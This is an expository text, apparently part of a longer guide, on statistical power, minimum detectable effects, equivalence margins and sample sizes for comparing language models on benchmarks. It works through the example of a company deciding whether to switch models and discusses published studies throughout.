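The disagreement rate matters as much as the size of the benchmark. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* calculates that detecting a 2-point gap takes 1,372 questions if the models disagree on 7% of them, 2,941 at 15% and 4,904 at 25%. An analysis that ignores the pairing would need 6,039 questions to tell 80% from 82%. The next table gives minimum detectable effects for some well-known benchmarks. Sabr Research's values assume an unpaired comparison of scores near 50%, and the paired values assume that the models disagree on 16% of questions, as A and B do.

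| Benchmark | Questions | Unpaired, accuracy near 50% | Paired, 16% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 15.2 points | 8.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

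Sabr Research treats any reported gap below the minimum detectable effect as noise, which is too strict. A's observed lead of 3.0 points is significant even though the minimum detectable effect is 3.5, because an observed gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 2.5 points. The minimum detectable effect is useful for planning an evaluation, because it estimates how large a true gap must be for the evaluation to detect it reliably. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more useful.

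*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) studies how stored memories drift when different language models use them. One change to the method shifted a score by 0.009 on 172 cases, but the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, so the paper sensibly concludes that the data cannot distinguish a small effect from none. It also estimates that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. That estimate is much less reliable, because the 0.009 could itself be mostly noise.

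### Choosing the inputs

The company should plan for δ, the smallest lead that would justify switching. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, are wary of this common practice because the true effect may be smaller than the smallest one that matters, which makes a significant result less likely than planned. That is a serious problem for a researcher who needs a discovery, but less so for the company, which loses nothing by missing a lead too small to justify switching.

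The disagreement rate is easier to estimate, because two models usually disagree at similar rates on different samples of the same kind of question. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, checked this with 144 systems from a reading-comprehension contest. Across pairs of systems, agreement rates on the public validation questions and the hidden test questions correlated at 0.99.

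That paper brought power analysis to wide attention in language research. For the tasks in GLUE, a set of benchmarks popular at the time, Card and colleagues compared the minimum detectable effect with the average improvement papers claimed. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.62 points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.63. They suggested enlarging such test sets or retiring them. When no formula exists, as with BLEU, they recommended simulating many datasets with the assumed gap, running the planned test on each and counting how often the result is significant.

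Detecting a drop in rare errors takes a large sample, even when the relative drop is big. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and a successor that halves this rate. Eight safety test suites, with up to 2,100 prompts, had between 15% and 59% power to detect the improvement. Reaching 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test that treats the two sets of answers as independent. Pairing the two models' answers by prompt could reduce this to about 1,600 at best, if the new model never fails on a prompt where the old one succeeded.

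The company needs more questions if they are related or if it makes several comparisons. If the questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 between the differences in a group, as in the earlier example, it needs about 6,000 instead of 3,100. If it instead makes nine comparisons and divides the significance level by nine, 2.77 replaces 1.96, which raises the 3,100 to about 5,200. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies of a language model. One of its tests against a margin had a planned power of 52% without adjustment for multiple comparisons and 19% with it, even assuming that the two configurations were equally accurate.

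### Proving more than a lead above zero

A significant result on 3,100 questions would show that A's lead is above zero, but the company wants to know whether it is above or below 2 points. The number of questions needed to test that depends on how far the true lead is from the 2-point threshold.

To show equivalence within δ, the estimate has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. If the true gap is zero, the test can fail on either side, so 80% power allows a 10% failure rate on each. This replaces 0.84 with 1.28, and the requirement becomes

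$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2\,d}{\delta^2} = \frac{8.56\,d}{\delta^2}$$

For a threshold of 2 points, that is about 3,400 questions. If the true gap is 1 point, nearly all the risk is on one side, and only 1 point of room remains. The formula is then approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,d}{(\delta - |\Delta|)^2} = \frac{6.18\,d}{(\delta - |\Delta|)^2}$$

which gives about 9,900. To show that a lead exceeds δ, the company can use the same formula with $\Delta - \delta$ as the distance.

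| Aim, with δ at 2 points | True lead | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the lead is above 2 points | 5 points | 1,100 |
| Show that the lead is above 2 points | 4 | 2,500 |
| Show that the lead is above 2 points | 3 | 9,900 |
| Show that the lead is above 2 points | 2.5 | 39,600 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points | 1 | 9,900 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points | 0 | 3,400 |

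If A's true lead is exactly 2 points, adding questions will not settle whether it exceeds the threshold. In a large sample, the minimum-effect test will wrongly indicate a lead above 2 points about 5% of the time, the equivalence test will wrongly indicate a negligible lead about 5% of the time, and the comparison will stay undecided the other 90%. On the original 1,000 questions, A's true lead would have to be about 5.1 points for the minimum-effect test to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 2 points.

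With about 9,900 questions, the company has at least an 80% chance of a clear answer if A's true lead is between −1 and 1 point or at least 3 points. If the true lead is between 1 and 3 points, the company may well have to decide without a clear answer. The closer the true lead is to the break-even point, though, the less the company loses by choosing wrongly.

### More answers to the same questions

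A lab that can't find more questions can ask each one several times. Miller's sample-size formula covers this by separating differences between questions from randomness in the answers:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' long-run averages, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of single answers, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. The first factor is 7.85 for a significance level of 0.05 and 80% power.

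Detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions when $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and there is no randomness in the answers, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. In another example, with 198 questions and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ both equal to 1/6, raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Both examples repeat the error in Miller's calculation of the benefit of pairing. For the stated correlation of 0.5, $\omega^2$ should be 1/12, not 1/9. The corrected results are 727 questions in the first example and a fall in the minimum detectable effect from 12.9 to 6.8 points in the second. The advice to write about 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since real answers are usually somewhat random.

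Asking each question several times reduces the number of questions needed but increases the total number of answers. Suppose again that randomness in the answers contributes twice as much to A and B's standard error as the choice of questions. With four answers per question, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,260 questions instead of 3,100, but each model must give about 5,000 answers instead of 3,100. Adding new questions is therefore more efficient than repeating old ones, unless new questions are scarce or expensive to write.

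### Ranking models with ten questions

Many developers shrink their benchmarks to save time and money. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used existing results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on three other benchmarks to check how often a small selection of questions ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. It defines the minimum detectable ability difference as the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which the two rankings agree at least 80% of the time.

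With ten questions, no selection method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The best method at this size, Anchor Points, groups questions by how earlier models responded to them and picks one from each group. With ten random questions from MMLU, models had to be at least 20 points apart to be ranked reliably. With about 250 questions, this minimum detectable ability difference was 2 points or less for every method, and random selection did about as well as the others.

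Small selections of questions are least useful for ranking similar models, which are the ones developers most often need to compare. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of the pairs were at most 5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, and no selection of 25 questions could reliably rank those pairs.

A minimum detectable ability difference of 2 points is a much weaker guarantee than a minimum detectable effect of 2 points. The first is the true gap needed to rank two models correctly 80% of the time, which is only 0.84 standard errors. The second is the gap needed for 80% power to find a significant difference, which is 2.80 standard errors. With 250 random questions and models that disagree on 16% of them, the minimum detectable ability difference is 2.1 points and the minimum detectable effect is 7.1 points. A developer choosing which of many versions to work on next may accept a wrong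 choice one time in five, but someone who wants to announce that one model is better needs far more questions.

### Counting training runs

When a lab compares training methods, adding questions to the benchmark eventually stops lowering the minimum detectable effect. If the lab trains A and B once each, and scores vary between trainings with the standard deviation of 1 point used earlier, the minimum detectable effect is at least 4 points, however long the benchmark is.

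Knopov and Shvai use their model of seeds and items to calculate how many training runs per method, $R$, an equivalence test needs if the methods are equally good:

$$R \ge \frac{2(\sigma^2 + v)(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs, $v$ is the variance from the choice of items, and $\pi$ is the desired power. At a level of 0.05 and 80% power, the two $z$ terms are again 1.645 and 1.28. If all runs share one benchmark and the lab only wants to compare the methods on that benchmark, the observed variance of the runs' scores replaces $\sigma^2 + v$. Mistakenly adding $v$ to that variance would raise the requirement on the film-review task SST-2 from 5 runs per method to 20.

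One comparison of two samplers used two runs per method and an equivalence margin of 0.01 in AUROC. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0080, so the formula requires 10.9 runs per method, or 12 after a correction for small samples. With only two, the chance of showing equivalence was about 3%, so the inconclusive result was nearly certain from the start.

Twelve runs per method would be enough only if the samplers were exactly equal. If the true difference was the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would give 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. With equal samplers, halving the margin to 0.005 raises the requirement from 12 runs to 45, and doubling it to 0.02 lowers it to 4. Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs anyway, because the formula is unreliable below that.

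Some tasks require more runs than any realistic budget allows. On RTE, the small language task where fine-tuning is unstable, showing that two methods are equivalent to within one percentage point would take 636 runs per method. Showing equivalence to within five points would still take 27 runs per method.

### Pilot studies

These formulas need an estimate of the variance, and two runs per method give a very poor one. In the sampler comparison, the variance was so uncertain that the required number of runs could have been anywhere from 4 to several thousand. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot study, a small experiment to estimate the variance before choosing the size of the main one. They leave the pilot runs out of the final test, because otherwise the number of runs would depend on the data being tested.

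They tested this procedure on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. Both "methods" came from this collection, so the true difference was zero. In each of 5,000 trials, they drew five runs per method as a pilot, put the pilot's variance into the formula and then drew fresh runs for the equivalence test. The target was 80% power.

| Margin (accuracy) | Power with the pilot's variance | Power with an upper bound | Average total runs, pilot included |
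|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 points | 66% | 80% | 34, or 50 with the bound |
| 1 point | 60% | 78% | 77, or 121 with the bound |

About two-thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small. A variance estimated from few runs is more often too low than too high, because a few very high estimates offset many low ones. A few seeds also gave these classifiers unusually bad results. Ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time, which makes the variance look smaller than it is.

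Planning with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the variance guards against a pilot estimate that is too low. With five runs per method, the upper end is about 1.74 times the pilot's estimate. Using it restored most of the power lost to low estimates, and took about one and a half times as much compute. This was tested on only one collection of small networks, but a low variance estimate would reduce power elsewhere too.

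The same precaution works for questions. If A and B disagree on 16 of 100 pilot questions, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 24%, so detecting a 2-point gap could take from 2,000 to 4,800 questions. Using the upper 80% bound of about 19% gives about 3,800 questions.

Pilots are much less reliable for estimating the gap itself. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) warn in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that a pilot with a statistically significant result has probably overestimated the effect by a lot, and that researchers often use such estimates to plan larger trials.

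### Why significant leads from small tests are too large

On 200 questions, a gap between A and B is significant only if it reaches about 5.5 points. If A's true lead is 3 points, any significant lead for A on a test of this size is therefore an overestimate. On larger tests, smaller gaps can be significant, so fewer accurate estimates fail to reach significance. The next table shows this for the same 3-point lead.

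| Questions | Power | Smallest significant lead | Average significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 5.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 66% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 4,000 | over 99% | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. It is about 2.4 for the 200 questions and 1.2 for the 1,000. At 80% power it is 1.12, which is usually tolerable, but it rises quickly once power falls below 50%. Below 10% power, a significant result also has a considerable chance of favouring the wrong system.

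van Zwet and Cator proved that the exaggeration always grows as power falls. They also proved that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. For A and B on 200 questions, the figure would be about 86%.

A lab that uses a significant pilot result to plan its main study can therefore choose far too few questions. If a 200-question pilot shows a lead of 7.1 points, the average among significant results, the sample-size formula gives only about 250 questions. If the true lead is 3 points, the main study would have a power of about 22%.

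van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated how common the problem is in medicine from 23,747 randomized trials. The median power to detect the true effect was 13%, and at that power significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. The trials were not necessarily badly planned, since most aim for high power against an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments have smaller effects than that.

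Language model evaluations can have the same selection problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases that language models fail to mention, averaging 3.4 percentage points. The smallest, between 1.5 and 2.2 points, came from experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections for multiple testing, which the paper notes is consistent with its minimum detectable effects. The other experiments could therefore have found biases of that size only by overestimating them.

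One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero, and pulls noisy ones further. If true gaps in a field follow a normal curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate is

$$\text{shrunken gap} = \text{gap} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

With the sceptical prior from the earlier section, which has a standard deviation $\tau$ of 1 point, A's lead of 3.0 points shrinks to about 1.2. This correction is only as reliable as the estimate of $\tau$. Van Zwet and colleagues could estimate the spread of effects from thousands of trials. To do the same, a lab would need a record of all its past comparisons, including the disappointing ones.

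Calculating the exaggeration for a particular study is difficult for a similar reason, since it requires guessing the true effect. Lakens (2025) notes in a blog post that Gelman now sees such calculations mainly as a rhetorical tool and would not use them in practice, although the 2014 paper recommends them before and after data collection. The calculations are still useful as a warning about small studies, but they cannot precisely correct a single result.

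The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results. If the company hears about new models only when their leads are significant, a model whose true lead over B is 1.5 points, too small to justify switching, will appear to lead by 3.2 points on average in tests of 1,000 questions. A comparison that somebody planned in advance and would have reported whatever the result doesn't have this bias.

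## Difficulties of fixing the threshold in advance

Calculating a sample size requires a threshold δ fixed in advance, but many evaluators don't have one at that stage. The benchmark may be too new for anyone to know how much a point on it matters, or the results may be meant for thousands of users with different costs. Evaluators may then be tempted to run the test first and choose δ afterwards.

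### Two headlines from one interval

If developers choose the threshold δ after seeing the results, they can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, using reasonable-sounding arguments and correct calculations. Suppose A leads B by 3.0 points on 1,000 questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.9 to 5.1. A's developer sets δ at 0.5 points, arguing that half a point means 5,000 fewer errors in a million tasks. A minimum-effect test then gives p ≈ 0.02, so A's developer concludes that the lead is important. B's developer sets δ at 5.5 points, arguing that users rarely notice anything smaller. An equivalence test also gives p ≈ 0.02, so B's developer concludes that the models are practically equal.

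Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe an extreme case of choosing the margin after seeing the data, which they call pathological. The analyst sets the margin just beyond whichever end of the 90% interval is farther from zero. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the margin becomes 0.51. The equivalence test then always succeeds, however different the two systems are. They also simulated milder cases, in which the analyst fitted the margin to the data only some of the time. The more closely the margin followed the data, the more often the test wrongly declared equivalence.

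They conclude that a valid test requires a margin independent of the data, but not necessarily one chosen beforehand. The maker of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, had not specified a non-inferiority margin for one of its trials. The FDA still accepted that the drug was non-inferior, because insulin trials had a standard margin of 0.4 percentage points on a blood-sugar measure and the trial's confidence interval ended at 0.3.

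By this reasoning, the company that uses B could calculate its 2-point threshold from its costs after seeing the scores, as long as the scores didn't influence any of the inputs. But outsiders can't check whether they did, and the company itself may not notice. If it can only estimate that an error costs between $1 and $4, δ could be anywhere from 4 points at the lowest cost to 1 point at the highest. A lead of 3.0 points on 10,000 questions, with a 90% interval from 2.3 to 3.7, is then negligible at the lowest cost and important at the highest. A manager who already wants to switch could justify it by choosing a higher estimate from that range.

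A margin chosen in advance can still be a bad one. Two trials of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, met their prespecified margin of 2 percentage points. An FDA advisory committee then judged the margin too wide, and the agency refused approval, partly because of the margin and partly because of possible liver damage.

### The smallest margin that the data support

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, reply that researchers should stop testing against a fixed margin and report the smallest margin that the data support. They write it as $\widehat{\Delta}_\alpha$ and require that

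$$\Pr(\mu < \widehat{\Delta}_\alpha) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the true gap. For A and B at α = 0.05, this margin is 5.1 points, the upper end of the 90% interval. It is almost the same number as in the pathological case, so it may seem odd that one pair of statisticians recommends what the other pair warns against.

Campbell and Gustafson consider only studies in which the true gap exceeds the fitted margin, and in those the test always makes a false claim. Koobs and Koning consider how often such studies occur, which is at most 5% of the time. B's developer can therefore safely report that A's lead is below 5.1 points, but it would be a mistake to call 5.1 points negligible just because the data supported that figure.

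Koobs and Koning argue that such a bound is more useful for decisions than a verdict. If the loss from a decision grows with the true gap, the loss calculated at $\widehat{\Delta}_\alpha$ is an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence. The company that keeps B forgoes $12,000 for each point of A's lead and saves $24,000 in switching costs. At a lead of 5.1 points, it would be about $37,000 worse off than if it had switched, which it couldn't work out from the verdict "undecided at 2 points".

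They accept that a fixed margin is enough when the loss depends only on which side of δ the true gap falls, as it might under a regulator's pass mark. They think such cases are rare, because people who faced them wouldn't find δ so hard to choose. This goes a little too far, because the company has a break-even point at 2 points that is hard to pin down only because the cost of an error is uncertain. But the loss from a wrong choice grows gradually on either side of that point, so the bound is still useful.

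The statistician Ng raised an older objection, which Campbell and Gustafson discuss. If a researcher claims the narrowest margin within which the data show equivalence, the bound is valid, but a second study of the same size will confirm it only about half the time. When A leads by 0.9 points on 10,000 questions, the narrowest margin is 1.6 points. A repeat would show equivalence within 1.6 points about 50% of the time, and within the company's 2 points about 78% of the time.

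The bound also requires α to be fixed in advance. Someone who picks the most convenient margin from several confidence levels loses the guarantee. Koobs and Koning restore it with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. For each possible margin, the analyst calculates an e-value against the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. The margin for level α is the smallest one whose e-value reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. Readers can then choose α after seeing the results, and the actual error rate divided by the chosen α will average at most 1. This freedom makes the margins wider. If the e-value compares each margin with a true gap of zero, the 5% margin for A and B rises from 5.1 to about 7 points.

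### The changing meaning of a point

Even an evaluator with no wish to cheat may struggle to name a δ in advance, because the share of errors that one percentage point removes depends on the starting accuracy:

| Starting accuracy | Errors removed by a gain of 1 point | Gain that removes a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 5 points |
| 70% | 3.3% | 3 points |
| 90% | 10% | 1 point |
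| 98% | 50% | 0.2 points |

If every error costs the company the same amount, the threshold δ can stay at 2 points as scores rise. Once the company's model scores 98.5%, no rival can lead it by 2 points, and rightly so, because even a perfect model wouldn't save enough to cover the cost of switching. But if a researcher had chosen 2 points by convention, the threshold would be out of reach only because scores can't exceed 100%.

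Defining the threshold δ as a share of the errors avoids this, but the test then needs many more questions when scores are near the top of the scale. At 98% accuracy, a tenth of the errors is 0.2 percentage points. Even if two models disagree on only 1% of questions, detecting a gap that small takes about 20,000 questions.

Experience could show which gaps matter in practice, as it did for translation scores, but benchmarks often stop separating new models before people gain that experience. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for benchmarks that could still separate three recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 30 items from each of eleven candidates and had each model answer every item ten times. An item counted as informative if at least one model got it right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 2 of 30 items qualified on MMLU-Pro, and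 8 of 30 on each of two other widely used tests, GPQA Diamond and IFEval. Samples of 30 are small, but a team that had spent a year learning how much a point on MMLU-Pro matters could hardly use that knowledge to compare these models.

### One upgrade, different users

The consequences that determine δ also differ between users, so a benchmark's developers can't choose one threshold for everybody. Xu and Wu give an example from IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions about their output. The official checker gives each answer a strict score and a loose score that ignores superficial formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average strict score fell by 3.9 points, but the average loose score fell by only 0.04 points. The upgrade could be a serious problem for a company whose software reads the answers, yet make no difference to one whose staff read them.

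The same upgrade also changed running costs unevenly. It raised the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that vendors charge for) by 36% on IFBench and lowered it by 12% on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. If the price per token were the same for both versions, the extra cost per task, and therefore δ, would rise for work like IFBench and fall for work like SuperGPQA.

Medicine has the same problem. No single margin would have satisfied everyone when a trial compared the eye drug Avastin with its much more expensive rival Lucentis. Before the trial, some observers thought the margin of 5 letters on an eye chart was too generous, while many doctors switched to Avastin without waiting for the result because the price difference was so large.

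### Rare and severe failures

The company's δ of 2 points assumes that an error costs $2 on average. Suppose there is also a rare kind of error, such as deleting a customer's records, that costs $20,000. The company's formula gives a separate threshold for such errors:

$$\delta_{\text{severe}} = \frac{0.02 + 0.02}{20{,}000} = 0.000002$$

This is two in a million tasks, or 0.0002 percentage points. One more severe error would cost the company more than the $12,000 it expects to gain from A's 3-point lead.

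No ordinary benchmark can test a threshold this small. If A makes no severe errors on 1,000 questions, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 1,800 in the company's 600,000 tasks. The company therefore has to treat severe errors as a separate outcome, look for them with tests designed to provoke them, and limit the damage with safeguards such as backups. Drug regulators also judge severe harms separately. They counted possible liver damage against ximelagatran even though its trials had met the margin for strokes.

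### Average gains and individual losses

A threshold for the average gap doesn't limit how much worse a new model may be on particular tasks. Xu and Wu measured this by having each of the three OpenAI models answer 900 items 50 times each. The items came from SuperGPQA (500), IFBench (300) and Omni-MATH hard (100), a set of olympiad mathematics problems. They called an item reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant after a correction for testing many items.

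| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average change | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

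The direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol also had both reliably better and reliably worse items on every benchmark. Across the upgrades, average gains reached 7.3 points and the share of reliably worse items reached 8.3%, though on different benchmarks. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because when Xu and Wu shuffled each item's 100 answers between the two models and reran the analysis 1,000 times, at least 95% of the runs found no changed items. The shares would probably be lower on a typical workload, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change.

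The 65 questions that only B got right are weaker evidence about a switch to A, because each model answered each question only once. Xu and Wu checked how misleading single answers are by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each model and item. Over all upgrades and benchmarks, 457 items had reliably changed, but 232 of these showed no change between the single answers. The single answers showed 396 changes, 51 of them on items where the two models' success rates were practically equal.

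*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar pattern for small open models, based on ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen3-8B scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B, but it did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B, and did reliably better on 11.0% and reliably worse on 10.3%.

These shares are less trustworthy than Xu and Wu's. Cacioli adapts an index that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed, and applies the same standard error to every item in a comparison. A shift of two answers out of ten therefore counts as reliable, even though an item whose true success rate stays at 50% will shift by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli's check against chance doesn't seem to solve this, because its limits come from randomizing only the direction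 of each change. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for Llama, with 426 changed items in one part and 591 in another. The Qwen result is stronger, since half of the changed items shifted by at least nine answers out of ten, far more than chance would explain.

The item-level threshold of 20 points is a convention, so Xu and Wu repeated their analysis with thresholds from 10 to 25 points. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, raising the threshold from 10 to 25 points lowered the share of worse items from 5.2% to 4.6% on SuperGPQA, from 9.0% to 7.3% on IFBench, and from 6.0% to 3.0% on Omni-MATH hard, where each percentage point is one item. Every upgrade still had both better and worse items on every benchmark.

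Thresholds of 10 and 15 points give nearly identical results because, with 50 answers per model, an item's success rate has to change by about 15 points to be significant after the correction, even in the most favourable case. The similarity therefore doesn't show that smaller changes are rare. A company that cares about a 10-point drop on an important task would need more answers to that task, whatever threshold it chose.

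### Three recent choices of δ

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the margin before collecting any data. The study audited 12 language models as essay graders and included five version changes. Sunkavalli expected "silent drift", in which a new version grades more strictly or leniently while its agreement with human graders stays practically the same. The measure of agreement was a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, and the margin for equivalence was 0.02. All five changes shifted the average grade, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, but none passed the equivalence test:

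| Version change | 90% interval for the change in agreement | Compared with zero | Compared with 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 0.025 to 0.059 | changed | larger |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.128 to −0.090 | changed | larger |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.021 to −0.001 | changed | undecided |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 0.122 to 0.172 | changed | larger |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −0.013 to 0.030 | undecided | undecided |

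Sunkavalli calls silent drift refuted, which is right for three of the changes, but the other two are undecided under the study's own margin of 0.02. The interval for Opus misses equivalence by only 0.001, so this change would have counted as silent drift with a margin of 0.025. Sunkavalli gives no reason for choosing 0.02. Fixing the margin in advance prevented it from being tailored to the results, but didn't give it a practical meaning.

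Guo and colleagues chose an equivalence margin that was too wide for their argument. They wanted to show that language models fail at long puzzles because they lose track, not because they prefer short reasoning. They counted a gain of at least 5 points from training on solutions of ideal length as a sign of such a preference. They also used 5 points as the equivalence margin when they tested whether a prompt encouraging longer reasoning made any difference. A gain of 4.9 points would have counted as no difference, although it is nearly as large as the effect they wanted to rule out. They acknowledge the overlap and call the equivalence result suggestive.

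The 5-point margin also came partly from the experiment itself, since it roughly matches the average gain when the models were told the ideal length. Guo and colleagues' theory predicted a gain of less than 2 points for the prompt, so 2 points would have been a more informative margin. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points over three runs (p = 0.38 in a test against zero). From these figures, the equivalence test gives p ≈ 0.01 with a margin of 5 points but p ≈ 0.12 with a margin of 2, so the stricter test would have been inconclusive.

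In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) avoided choosing a margin. Ferrara altered the internal computations of language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. In 11,216 paired trials on two models, the answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Ferrara then reported the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would succeed, 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. Koobs and Koning recommend this kind of bound, and anyone who considers 0.15 points negligible can accept the result as equivalence.

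The bound covers only the measure Ferrara calculated it for. One of the two models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, which fixes its AUROC at exactly 0.5 and probably helps make the bound so tight. However, the confidence this model stated with its answers did separate altered from unaltered runs, with an AUROC of 0.647.

### What each remedy gives up

Preregistration, which means publishing δ and the planned analysis before the test, is the most direct protection against a threshold chosen to fit the results. It works only if outsiders can verify the date. Sunkavalli uploaded the plan to a public archive after collecting the data. The archive shows that the plan matches an earlier record, but Sunkavalli controlled that record, so readers have to trust its date.

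A plan can also be ambiguous in other ways. Sunkavalli predicted that averaging repeated grades would make a model as accurate as a second human grader, but didn't specify how many of the four essay sets this had to hold for. The best model reached that accuracy on one set. Sunkavalli counted this as a failure and disclosed the ambiguity.

A company that preregisters the threshold δ also can't adjust it when circumstances change for reasons unrelated to the results. If A's price falls between the plan and the decision, 2 points is no longer the company's break-even point. The company can keep some flexibility by fixing the formula for δ and the cost of an error in advance and filling in the prices later, which keeps the threshold independent of the scores.

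Campbell and Gustafson add that researchers who want a publishable result are not the best people to set their own margins. They suggest leaving this to an independent party, such as journal reviewers who assess the margin before the study starts. A large customer could set the margin for an AI product, though it would then reflect that customer's costs.

Evaluators can avoid having to agree on a single δ by reporting the conclusion for a range of values. On 1,000 questions, A's lead is important for any δ below 0.9 points, negligible for any δ above 5.1, and undecided in between. This needs no correction for the number of thresholds, because a false claim of equivalence at any of them requires the true gap to lie beyond the same end of the interval, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that the report now contains several conclusions, and a developer can still put the most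 flattering one in the headline.

If a paper reports only a confidence interval, readers have to choose δ themselves, and they too will choose it after seeing the result. This is less worrying when they would also suffer the consequences of a wrong decision, as a company choosing a model for its own use would. But readers who have no δ in mind may just check whether the interval includes zero, which amounts to a significance test.

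Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval together with a margin fixed in advance, so that readers can see both the conclusion and how much it depends on the margin. The company could publish its interval of 0.9 to 5.1 points, its δ of 2 points and the costs it used to calculate δ. Another company with the same costs, except that each error costs it $10, could then calculate that its own δ is 0.4 points and that the same interval justifies switching to A.

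## What published model comparisons report

Few published model comparisons report an interval, a threshold of importance and the costs used to set that threshold. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

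The 16% figure includes papers that report only a standard deviation as well as those that run a full paired test. Bean and colleagues did not count how many papers reported effect sizes or thresholds of importance, so the share that report everything a reader needs is probably much lower. The figure is also approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52 across all the questions in the review. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and everything since 2024. Practice may have improved since then, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, still describes the adoption of statistical methods as uneven.

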